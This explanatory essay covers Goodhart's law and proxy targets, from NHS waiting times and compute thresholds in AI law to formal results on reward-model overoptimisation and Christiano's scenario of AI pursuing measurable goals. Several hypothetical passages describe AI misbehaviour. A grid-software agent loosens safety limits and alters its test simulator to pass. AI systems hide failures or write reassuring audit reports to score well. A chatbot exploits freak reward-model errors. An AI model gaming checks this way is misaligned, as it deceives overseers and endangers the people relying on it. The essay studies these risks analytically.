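By this estimate, the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. It also distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to order more tests and admit more people to wards. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been a way to meet the four-hour limit. Even so, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that the death rate within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

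The estimate assumes that doctors did not choose healthier patients to treat faster. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in the characteristics they could observe, but doctors may have noticed things that were not in the records. The fall in deaths varied with how ill the patients were and not with how full the wards were, so the faster care probably did more good than the extra admissions. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a separate study of more than 5 million patients, which linked delays of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients. That study is observational, so sicker patients may account for part of the link.

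If long waits are themselves dangerous and the easiest way to improve the four-hour figure is to treat people sooner, a manager who cares only about that figure will still save lives. But the benefit may stop once the target is met. Hospitals also had to start planned treatment within 18 weeks of a referral, and Medical Xpress' *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (2023) reports that they made less effort once enough patients met that limit. The researchers suggested that hospitals may have put the target ahead of clinical need.

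### Why AI laws count arithmetic

Legislators who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have no measure as close to their goal as waiting times are to prompt service. Several have chosen to count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Capability is in turn a proxy for danger, because a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

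Its main attraction is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Suppose a company plans to run 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The total is

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

A regulator can roughly check the amount of computing used to train a model against the company's bills for chips and electricity. No one can test what a model can do until it exists, and by then its developer may already be using it internally.

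The company in this example would cross the European Union's threshold but not the American ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of computation that triggers a legal duty. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it accepts, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

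California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many. New York and Illinois have adopted the same figure. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that it matches the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The states add a revenue test. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, any developer of a model above the threshold has some duties, and those with annual revenue over $500 million have more. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's SB 315 also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid the extra duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. The law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

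Revenue presumably stands for the ability to bear these costs, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up might raise 3 billion dollars from investors and train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations before it has sold anything. Because the test uses last year's sales, the start-up would have the lighter duties and no yearly audit, while an established company with the same model would have the full set of duties.

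### A better model with less compute

A compute threshold can stop working even if nobody tries to avoid it. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then refine it for particular kinds of work (post-training). Until recently, most used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training, so a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

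In Epoch AI's example, a company that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. If compute fell in proportion to cost, a model that used to take 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵. An equally capable model would then no longer meet the American definitions, but it would still exceed the European threshold.

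OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons for the change. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time or compute to apply the new methods to a larger model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before California adopted SB 53, so there was no American law to avoid. The case looks like what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure by a change in regime, because the relationship between compute and capability changed when the methods did.

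The count is also ambiguous. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if one includes the experiments beforehand. A developer can also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. The smaller model may then fall above or below the threshold depending on whether its total includes the compute that went into the larger one.

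Sara Hooker, who then ran a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made a broader case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by giving it tools or more time to reason. If legislators use compute at all, she would prefer a threshold that is adjusted as the field changes, alongside other measures of risk.

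Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. They accept that it is a crude proxy but argue that it is still the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because it is easy to measure, hard to disguise and known in advance, and because it spares small developers who could not afford that much computation. They say regulators should then use other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, to decide which precautions the model needs.

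Hooker agrees with Heim and Koessler on most of the facts, but they disagree about how much harm a model below the compute threshold could do and whether legislators will keep the threshold up to date. The EU's rule is fairly close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, since the Commission can designate a dangerous model regardless of its compute. Hooker's criticism applies more to the American laws, because they define a frontier model by its compute alone. In California, for example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model even if it can design a pathogen.

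### Who updates the number?

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because computation gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European threshold will cover many more. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. As methods improve, a fixed threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model while burdening the developers of many ordinary ones.

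The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Experts and national governments had urged an update, but by April the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

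Delay in moving the compute threshold has some advantages. A company that starts a six-month training run wants to know which duties will apply when it ends, and a regulator who can move the threshold easily will face lobbying every time she does. But the threshold is useful only while it separates the riskiest models from the rest, and the Commission has to move it to keep it useful.

### Thresholds for what a model can do

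AI companies' own safety frameworks use thresholds that track the danger more closely, committing the company to stronger safeguards once a model can do particular harmful things. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model of any size reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

No company can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they make a weapon. Companies rely instead on substitutes such as written questions about laboratory work, which can have the same faults as coding benchmarks. The results are often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for stricter protections, but it applied them because it could no longer rule this out. That was cautious, but a company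 under more commercial pressure could decide from equally unclear results that the protections weren't needed.

The companies mostly do the measuring themselves, much as the hospitals did, and outsiders who take part depend on what the company shows them. When METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a summary by Globaia, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

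Illinois's audits may close part of this gap. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended. But each company writes its own framework and hires its own auditor. A developer that set its thresholds too high could follow its procedures, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

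### Futarchy: betting on a measure of welfare

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes futarchy, a form of government that would make far more depend on a single measure of national welfare. Voters would elect representatives to define the measure, and prediction markets would decide which policies would raise it. The measure might start from national income and add terms for things like leisure, health and the environment.

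Suppose someone proposes a new tax. In one market, traders trade an asset that will pay out in proportion to the welfare index ten years from now, but only if the government adopts the tax. Otherwise the organisers cancel the trades and return the money. A second market works the same way, except that its asset pays out only if the government rejects the tax. If the first asset trades at 104 and the second at 101, traders expect the tax to raise the index by about 3 points, and the tax becomes law. A trader who thinks a price is wrong can make money by correcting it, so the markets should draw on knowledge that officials do not have.

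The policies chosen then depend on what the index measures. Suppose it leaves out privacy, and someone proposes a surveillance scheme that would raise national income slightly. A trader who is sure that people would hate the scheme, but that the index would rise, can make money by betting on the rise and has no reason to mention the problem. Anyone could propose policies, so the markets would in effect select the highest-scoring of thousands, and some of the winners would be those that sacrificed most of what the index omits.

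Hanson replies that it is not very hard to tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones after the fact. He argues that a measure that can do this is good enough, because governments today fail mainly by not using information people already have. Under his proposal, representatives would also keep managing the measure, so if it left out privacy, voters could demand that they add it.

That is a fair answer to anyone who expects the index to be perfect, since present governments also neglect things people value. But the nations Hanson has in mind did not choose their policies to score well on his index. National income and lifespan may separate Denmark from a failed state quite reliably and still be a poor guide to choosing between two policies designed to raise them. Representatives can repair the index only after someone notices the omission, and the EU's experience with a much simpler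 number suggests they might be slow. Some policies would be hard to reverse by then.

Hanson has also suggested trying the idea in companies, for example by letting traders estimate what a firm's shares would be worth with and without its chief executive. A share price omits a lot that matters to employees and neighbours, but it is much closer to what most shareholders want than any index is to what a whole country wants.

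## When does the substitution do the most damage?

Hanoi's rat-tail bounty and the four-hour target in English hospitals both tied rewards to a number that people could manipulate, but the bounty left Hanoi with more rats, while the target probably saved lives. Mathematical models explain part of the difference by showing when pursuing a proxy becomes worse than doing nothing. They simplify a great deal, so they fit some real cases better than others.

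### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but can tell a machine about only some of them. The person always wants more of every feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum. The machine raises the proxy as far as resources allow, and the proxy depends only on the features the person mentioned.

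They prove that if this process settles, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Suppose the machine has stopped with one of these features still above its minimum. Lowering that feature a little would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which the machine could use to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the machine had not yet reached the maximum. The argument doesn't depend on how the machine searches, and it would apply equally to a ministry maximizing a proxy under the same conditions.

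The main example is a website that ranks posts for its users. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is their sum. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the company uses revenue plus engagement as its proxy. The table tracks the site from an invented starting point and assumes that none of the four numbers can fall below zero.

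| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises by 4 and then falls by almost 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang have proved a similar result, that an agent optimising a limited set of quality measures must invest too little in the qualities the set omits.

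The damage depends on both the omission and the competition for resources. Cancelling a music lesson doesn't raise a school's mathematics scores if the school can't use the hour for mathematics.

### Worse than the best, or worse than before?

A feature can reach its minimum without causing disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or makes things worse without limit. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature adds less value or takes more resources than the last, so that trade-offs that are worthwhile at first become harmful. They prove that under this condition, and only under it, every incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited harm, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall low enough.

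Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, people care about two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best choice is to put 10 into each feature, which gives x = y = 3.32 and a total of 6.64. A machine that maximises x alone cuts y to zero. That still uses 1 of the 20, because 2⁰ is 1, and the remaining 19 gives x = 4.25, so the total is also 4.25.

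Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. If the world starts at (3, 3), worth 6, the machine makes it worse by 1.75. If it starts at (2, 2), worth 4, the floor under y prevents a loss, and the machine improves it by 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether a proxy will leave people worse off than before.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any scale of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose someone converts x + y into a score between 0 and 1 that ranks every state in the same order. Compactness now fails, even though the machine still maximises x and cuts y to zero, and people still prefer (3, 3) to the result.

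Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every achievable state with the highest true value has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

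In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point because y is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) because states with no y are worth at most 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department whose papers have some significance would be worse off if they had none, however many it published. The condition seems less likely to hold for people who have little to lose. For example, a clinic that offers hardly anything except vaccinations has few other services to cut to meet a vaccination target.

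All of these results describe where the process ends in the long run, not how quickly it gets there or what happens on the way. From (3, 3), a machine might first spend the 4 units of unused budget, which raises x to 3.58 and the total to 6.58. It then has to cut y. By the time y is down to 1, x is 4.17 and the total is 5.17. Cutting the last unit of y raises x by only 0.08. Someone who stopped this machine early would have gained from it, but a different machine could start cutting y at once.

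Most real targets don't last long enough, or affect events enough, to drive anything to its minimum, because ministers change, budgets run out and staff resist. The theorems therefore show the danger of unrestrained optimisation, but we can't use them to predict what a hospital target will do over four years.

### Small errors that keep paying

A proxy that omits nothing and is only slightly wrong can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for something useful only as a means.

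Suppose a firm's goal is to complete projects. Each is worth 100 points and takes 50 weeks, so a busy firm averages 2 points a week. The proxy also awards 5 points for every week in which the firm has plenty of cash, because cash pays for projects. Starting a project uses up the cash, so a firm that maximises its score will keep the cash, earn 5 points a week and never complete anything. The 5-point error outweighs the 100-point reward because the firm can collect it every week.

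This is one reason a proxy's accuracy, meaning how close its values are to the true ones, is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. The result comes from a single model case and depends on the firm being able to collect the mistaken reward indefinitely.

### Rare, enormous errors

When people select the highest scores, the damage depends on how large the largest errors are. Suppose a funder is choosing among 10,000 programmes, of which half are good, worth 10 points each, and half are worth nothing. Her estimates are accurate except that a clerical error adds between a hundred and several thousand points to one programme in every 1,000. Ten programmes therefore have inflated scores, and on average five of them are good.

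If she funds the top 5,000, she gets 4,995 good programmes and 5 worthless ones, with an average value of 9.99. If she funds only the top ten, she gets the ten slips, whose average value is 5, the same as she would expect from picking ten programmes at random.

Her errors are heavy-tailed, meaning they are occasionally enormous, so the extreme scores are mostly error. With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, very large errors are so rare that a higher score remains better evidence of quality. If her errors were normal with a standard deviation of 5, the odds that a programme was good would be about 7 to 1 at an estimate of 10 and about 400 to 1 at an estimate of 20, so being more selective would keep helping.

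In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several such cases, all with errors independent of the goal. When both the goal and the errors are normally distributed, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, although the measure becomes a poorer guide to differences among the top candidates. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors have a somewhat heavier, exponential tail, the goal eventually stops rising but doesn't fall. When the errors follow a power law, with a still heavier tail, the goal rises, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, the measure becomes more reliable at the very top.

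The fall happens because worse candidates need larger errors to pass the cut-off. When errors follow a power law, candidates that need larger errors typically overshoot the cut-off by more. The highest scores among those who pass therefore tend to belong to the worse candidates.

For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that strict selection may become counterproductive when the share of candidates selected falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. This threshold is roughly half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and about 14 per cent at 0.99. Picking the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than one could expect of a school test or a charity evaluation. The rule does not hold in every case. In one of their examples, the goal was also heavy-tailed, though less so than the errors, and the harm appeared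 only when they selected about one candidate in four million.

### Do AI reward models make enormous errors?

When developers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this precaution can fail when the errors in those scores are heavy-tailed.

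Suppose the original model gives a certain freak answer once in 100,000 replies, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at a million points. A chatbot that gives it once in 1,000 replies, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 990 points on average. Its KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.004, compared with about 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. The chatbot therefore scores far higher with only a tiny penalty, even though 999 in 1,000 of its replies are no better than before.

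If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true quality, this can't happen. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty then lets the true quality rise without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

They tested which case applies on two publicly available reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 strings generated by a chatbot, and also searched directly for text with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although one was ambiguous. The high-scoring text they found was so improbable, and its scores so modest, that exploiting it would have required a large KL divergence for very little reward.

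This is reassuring about those two models, but both are small and now old. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The optimistic result depends on independence, which Kwa and colleagues think probably fails in practice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose and then fell, so light tails may not be enough.

The funder's errors were independent of quality, so good and worthless programmes were equally likely to benefit from a slip. If only worthless programmes do, perhaps because their managers exaggerate, her top ten are all worthless, and she would do better to choose at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, there is no limit to how bad the selected options can be. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes another case in which the errors depend on the goal. In that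 case, lighter-tailed errors make the goal collapse sooner, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. An evaluator therefore needs to know which options have the large errors, as well as how large the errors are.

Such dependence can arise when a selected option changes its own surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually altered what its user wanted. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated how addictive the content would be. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the setting with the highest measured score gave a true satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling.

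### When a more capable optimiser is more dangerous

A more capable optimiser can also put more pressure on the same proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests. An agent that acts at random would get almost no changes accepted, so the grid would run as before. A very capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns and loosen the safety limits that trigger them. It could then alter the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Its reward would increase while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew.

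Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information a designer must supply to make a fixed proxy safe for an agent that always finds the highest-scoring achievable outcome. In their simplest version, it is

information needed = D/a

Here a is the chance that any particular outcome is achievable, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer needs a list of roughly 1/a safe outcomes, because if she identifies only one, the agent may be unable to bring it about.

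Suppose 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, and she wants at least an even chance of ending up with one of them. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.3 bits

If one outcome in a million is achievable, she must supply 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If it is one in a billion, she needs about 290 megabytes. AI developers could easily provide either amount. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is too large to meet, because an outcome in their example is a complete future history of the software, which might take terabytes to specify. The strength of their conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are among all possible outcomes, which nobody has measured.

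The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad tells you nothing about a nearly identical one. But people and reward models generalise between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, and argue that generalising will not help much if a whole group is hardly easier to achieve than one of its members. That condition seems doubtful for broad groups such as "the lights stay on", which an agent could achieve in many ways.

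The last assumptions are that the designer sets the objective once, before the agent has learned about its surroundings, and that the agent optimises it perfectly. In practice, developers revise their rewards. They also usually train a model for a limited time and then stop changing it, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model does not explicitly optimise an objective when people use it.

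A more hopeful companion result is that, however little information the designer can supply, moderately optimising some proxy does better than acting without information, as long as some of the options that look equally good in advance really differ. This shows that the same proxy can be useful to a weak optimiser and ruinous for a strong one. Pan and colleagues saw a small version of this when their larger traffic agents stopped cars on the side road, while the smaller ones let them merge. The companion result does not establish that a company's existing proxy is suitable, or how much optimisation is moderate.

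### Six conditions that make the damage worse

These models and the cases suggest six conditions to look for. Some follow from the theorems, and others are inferences from what happened in hospitals, charities and companies.

The substitution does the most damage when the proxy omits things that matter and that compete with the measured work for time, money or attention. An English hospital, for example, cancelled follow-up appointments so that it could see new eye patients. A surgeon could spend a given hour on only one of the two, and the target counted only the new patients.

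The substitution does more damage when there is strong pressure on the measure. A funder who takes the top ten on a list is exposed to far more error than one who takes the top half, and a company that searches thousands of answers is in a similar position to the top-ten funder. Weak pressure has a drawback too, since Welsh ambulance services had the eight-minute target without the sanctions and hardly improved.

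The substitution does more damage when feedback on the goal is slow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an overseer who keeps updating a machine's proxy can keep benefiting from it, but only if the machine changes the world slowly relative to how quickly she reacts. A hospital that cancels 50 necessary appointments a week will have cancelled about 200 if someone notices after a month, and 5,200 if nobody notices for two years. Neth points out that even someone who sees that things are getting worse may not know whether the proxy is responsible.

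The optimiser can affect the measurement by falsifying the figures, or by changing the people and conditions that produce them, as the recommendation algorithm did. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the second "performativity" and predicts that it will grow as AI systems become more influential. Reports that look honest can also shift once people know the policy that will evaluate them, and *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives a formula for that shift. In all these cases, a good score is no longer independent evidence that things are going well.

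The substitution does more damage when many actors share the proxy. Suppose ten funders use separate measures, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of overlooking some serious harm. The chance that all ten overlook it is one in ten billion. If they share one measure, the chance is 10 per cent. Sharing a measure does not change how often the average funder is wrong, but it can leave nobody in a position to notice. It also leaves the neglected work without other places to find support, as when most American law schools gave in to the same ranking. None of the theorems covers shared proxies, so this claim rests on inference.

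Substituting a proxy for a goal does more damage when the harm is irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between permanent losses and catastrophes from which people could recover. The distinction also matters on a smaller scale. An ambulance service that moved its depots out of the countryside can move them back, but it cannot bring back a villager who died waiting for an ambulance. Irreversibility prevents people from repairing the harm after they learn that a proxy has failed, though it does not make the failure more likely.

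### How four cases compare

The table applies these conditions to Gavi's payments for each reported child, forecasting contests, the reward models that AI companies use in training, and the compute thresholds in AI laws. E marks entries supported by data, experiments or documented cases, and I marks inferences.

| Condition | Gavi's payments | Forecasting contests | Reward models | Compute thresholds |
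|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted features matter and compete | Possibly, other health services (I) | Yes, sharing of reasons (E) and unscorable questions (I) | Yes, qualities that raters overlook (E) | Yes, better training methods (E) |
| Pressure is strong | Moderate (E) | Strong mainly near the top of the rankings (I) | Very strong (E) | Weak (I) |
| Feedback on the goal is slow | Yes, often years between surveys (E) | Yes, for distant events (E) | Quick for simple answers, slow for lasting effects (I) | Yes, catastrophes are rare (I) |
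| Optimiser can affect the measurement | Yes, governments compiled the counts (E) | Occasionally (E) | Increasingly, as models improve (I) | Partly, the count is ambiguous (E) |
| Many actors share the proxy | Yes, 51 countries (E) | Partly, similar scoring rules (E) | Partly, one model serves many users (I) | Yes, several American states use one figure (E) |
| Harm is irreversible | Not the payments (E), but perhaps for children who were missed (I) | Usually not (I) | Usually not at present (I) | Possibly, if a dangerous model escapes scrutiny (I) |

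The conditions differ in importance and interact, so ranking the cases by their number of entries would be misleading. Slow feedback, for example, can allow years of damage when there is strong pressure to pursue the proxy, but it does little harm if hardly anyone is pursuing it.

Gavi's trouble came mainly from paying governments for numbers they compiled themselves. There is little evidence that the payments drew effort away from other health services, although the theory of omitted features predicts they would. The damage was limited because there were household surveys that no government was paid to influence, and because Gavi could suspend the payments.

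Reward models fit the theory best. They are the only case of the four in which researchers have increased optimization pressure step by step and watched the true score rise and then fall, although the main experiment used another model in place of human judgement. Developers can also discover many failures within days and retrain. This will remain true only while the failures are visible, and a chatbot that gives pleasant but subtly bad advice could go undetected for a long time.

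In forecasting, most people have little to gain from distorting a probability, and few can influence the event. The larger loss probably comes from important questions that organisers never ask because nobody could score the answers. Researchers have not measured that loss. The theory of omitted features gives a reason to look for it but cannot show how big it is.

The models fit compute thresholds worst, because they describe someone who keeps pushing a proxy upwards, and no law rewards a company for using more compute. If anything, a threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The main danger is that a regulator will wrongly assume that an AI model below the threshold is harmless. That error would be serious if the AI model could do irreversible harm, but it would not result from someone driving unmentioned features to their minimum.

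### When is a proxy safe?

A proxy is fairly safe if the easiest way to improve it also achieves the goal, as seems to have been true of the four-hour target.

A proxy is also safe if the optimiser cannot affect anything the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted features stay fixed and the proxy values the others correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. A chess program that can only choose moves cannot affect anything else people value, but few organisations are so limited.

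Otherwise, a proxy may be safe for a while. In Neth's example, suppose the world starts at (1, 4), which is worth 5. Because x is scarce, adding a unit of it takes far fewer resources than adding a unit of y. A machine that raises x without wasting resources will increase the total until both features reach 3.32 and the total is 6.64. If it continues, the total falls to 4.25, below the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version: a proxy made up of the features that currently offer the most value for the resources they use is safe to pursue up to a point. This holds only if the machine wastes nothing, since one that destroyed a great deal of y to gain a little x would do harm immediately.

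In simple selection, choosing a higher score is still better on average if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, although the winner will usually be worse than its score suggests. A proxy known to be imperfect can also be worth using. In Neth's example, maximising x ends 2.4 points below the best result, so people are better off with the proxy if measuring y and pursuing the true value would lose them more than 2.4 points. If they start at (3, 3), they would do better still by changing nothing.

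To find out whether a proxy is safe, its users have to test it at the pressure they intend to apply. If the funder with 10,000 programmes had checked a random sample of her top 5,000, she would have found almost all of them good and had no warning about the top ten.

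## Could measurable goals steer the long-run future?

A bad target usually lasts until somebody with the power to change it notices the harm. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how a whole society might lose the ability to notice such harm or change its targets. In the main part of his scenario, AI systems do more and more of the world's work in pursuit of measurable goals, and these goals gradually displace what people want, without any sudden disaster.

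### Persuading Bob or helping him decide

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on voters like him and use the ones that work. Trial and error is little use if she wants to help Bob find out whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants, because she would have to wait years to learn whether her advice was good, and might never learn. She needs to understand politics and what Bob cares about. Christiano gives similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, or raising people's reported satisfaction versus helping them live well.

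Quick feedback gives the measurable goal a growing advantage. If the campaigner tests new messages every week, and each round persuades 1 per cent more voters than the last, she will be persuading 68 per cent more per round after a year. An adviser who cannot tell whether he helped Bob until the end of a four-year term will still be in his first round at that point.

Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because software can try far more strategies than a campaign team can. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints, for example, may at first catch more burglars. Once it runs out of easy improvements, it is more likely to reduce complaints by hiding its failures, discouraging people from complaining and giving them a false sense of security.

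For a while, people will notice such problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, nobody will be able to tell without help whether a correction has worked. People will then need AI for the corrections too, and will have to judge that AI by something they can measure. For example, a ministry that no longer trusts its crime figures might use an AI to audit them and rate it by how much the public trusts its reports. The AI could then earn a high rating by writing reassuring reports.

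Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and well-informed observers could disagree in good faith about whether life was improving. Many others might sense that something was wrong and support reform movements without knowing what to reform. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. There would be little sign of trouble in the published figures, since looking prosperous would be one of the systems' goals.

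This describes what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what they intend. Christiano said in the discussion below the post that he thought developers would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Would people notice?

One critic of the argument recalled the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer's plan contained. The plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. The critic thinks this is typical, and that people usually try a new technique on everything, soon notice where it gives absurd answers, and stop using it there.

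Dantzig, however, could read the recommendation before he ate anything. Defenders of Christiano's argument replied that an AI system with some autonomy can act before anyone checks, and that its mistakes may be much less obvious than a diet with a bathful of vinegar. One of them added that the scenario applies only when AI accounts for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, so earlier inventions are not a fair comparison. If so, the absence of trouble so far is weak evidence against the argument, and strong evidence for it might arrive too late to be useful.

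People can also pay for better measures. Household surveys exposed the inflated vaccination counts, and OpenAI paid engineers to find the faults in its coding benchmark. Both goals were expensive to measure, but somebody knew how to do it. Nobody knows how to measure whether Alice's election will lead to the society that Bob would want after thinking it over. The objection is therefore strong when a goal is merely expensive to measure, but weak when nobody knows how to measure it.

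The same critic asked why measurability deserved special attention when the AI of 2019 had other weaknesses that might distort its effects just as much. For example, it needed large amounts of data, and an economist has at most a few hundred annual figures for a country's national income. A defender answered that he expected AI to overcome the other weaknesses, and that its difficulty doing what people mean instead of what they measure was the most likely to persist. He expected AI to overcome that difficulty too, so their views were fairly close.

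### Could AI learn the harder tasks?

One objection is that a generally intelligent AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure, as people do. Christiano largely accepted this. He said that AI favours measurable goals because of the methods of machine learning, which mostly amount to trying many things and doing more of what works, and that this is not a necessary feature of AI. His argument is therefore a prediction about systems built with those methods, and it might not hold if the methods change.

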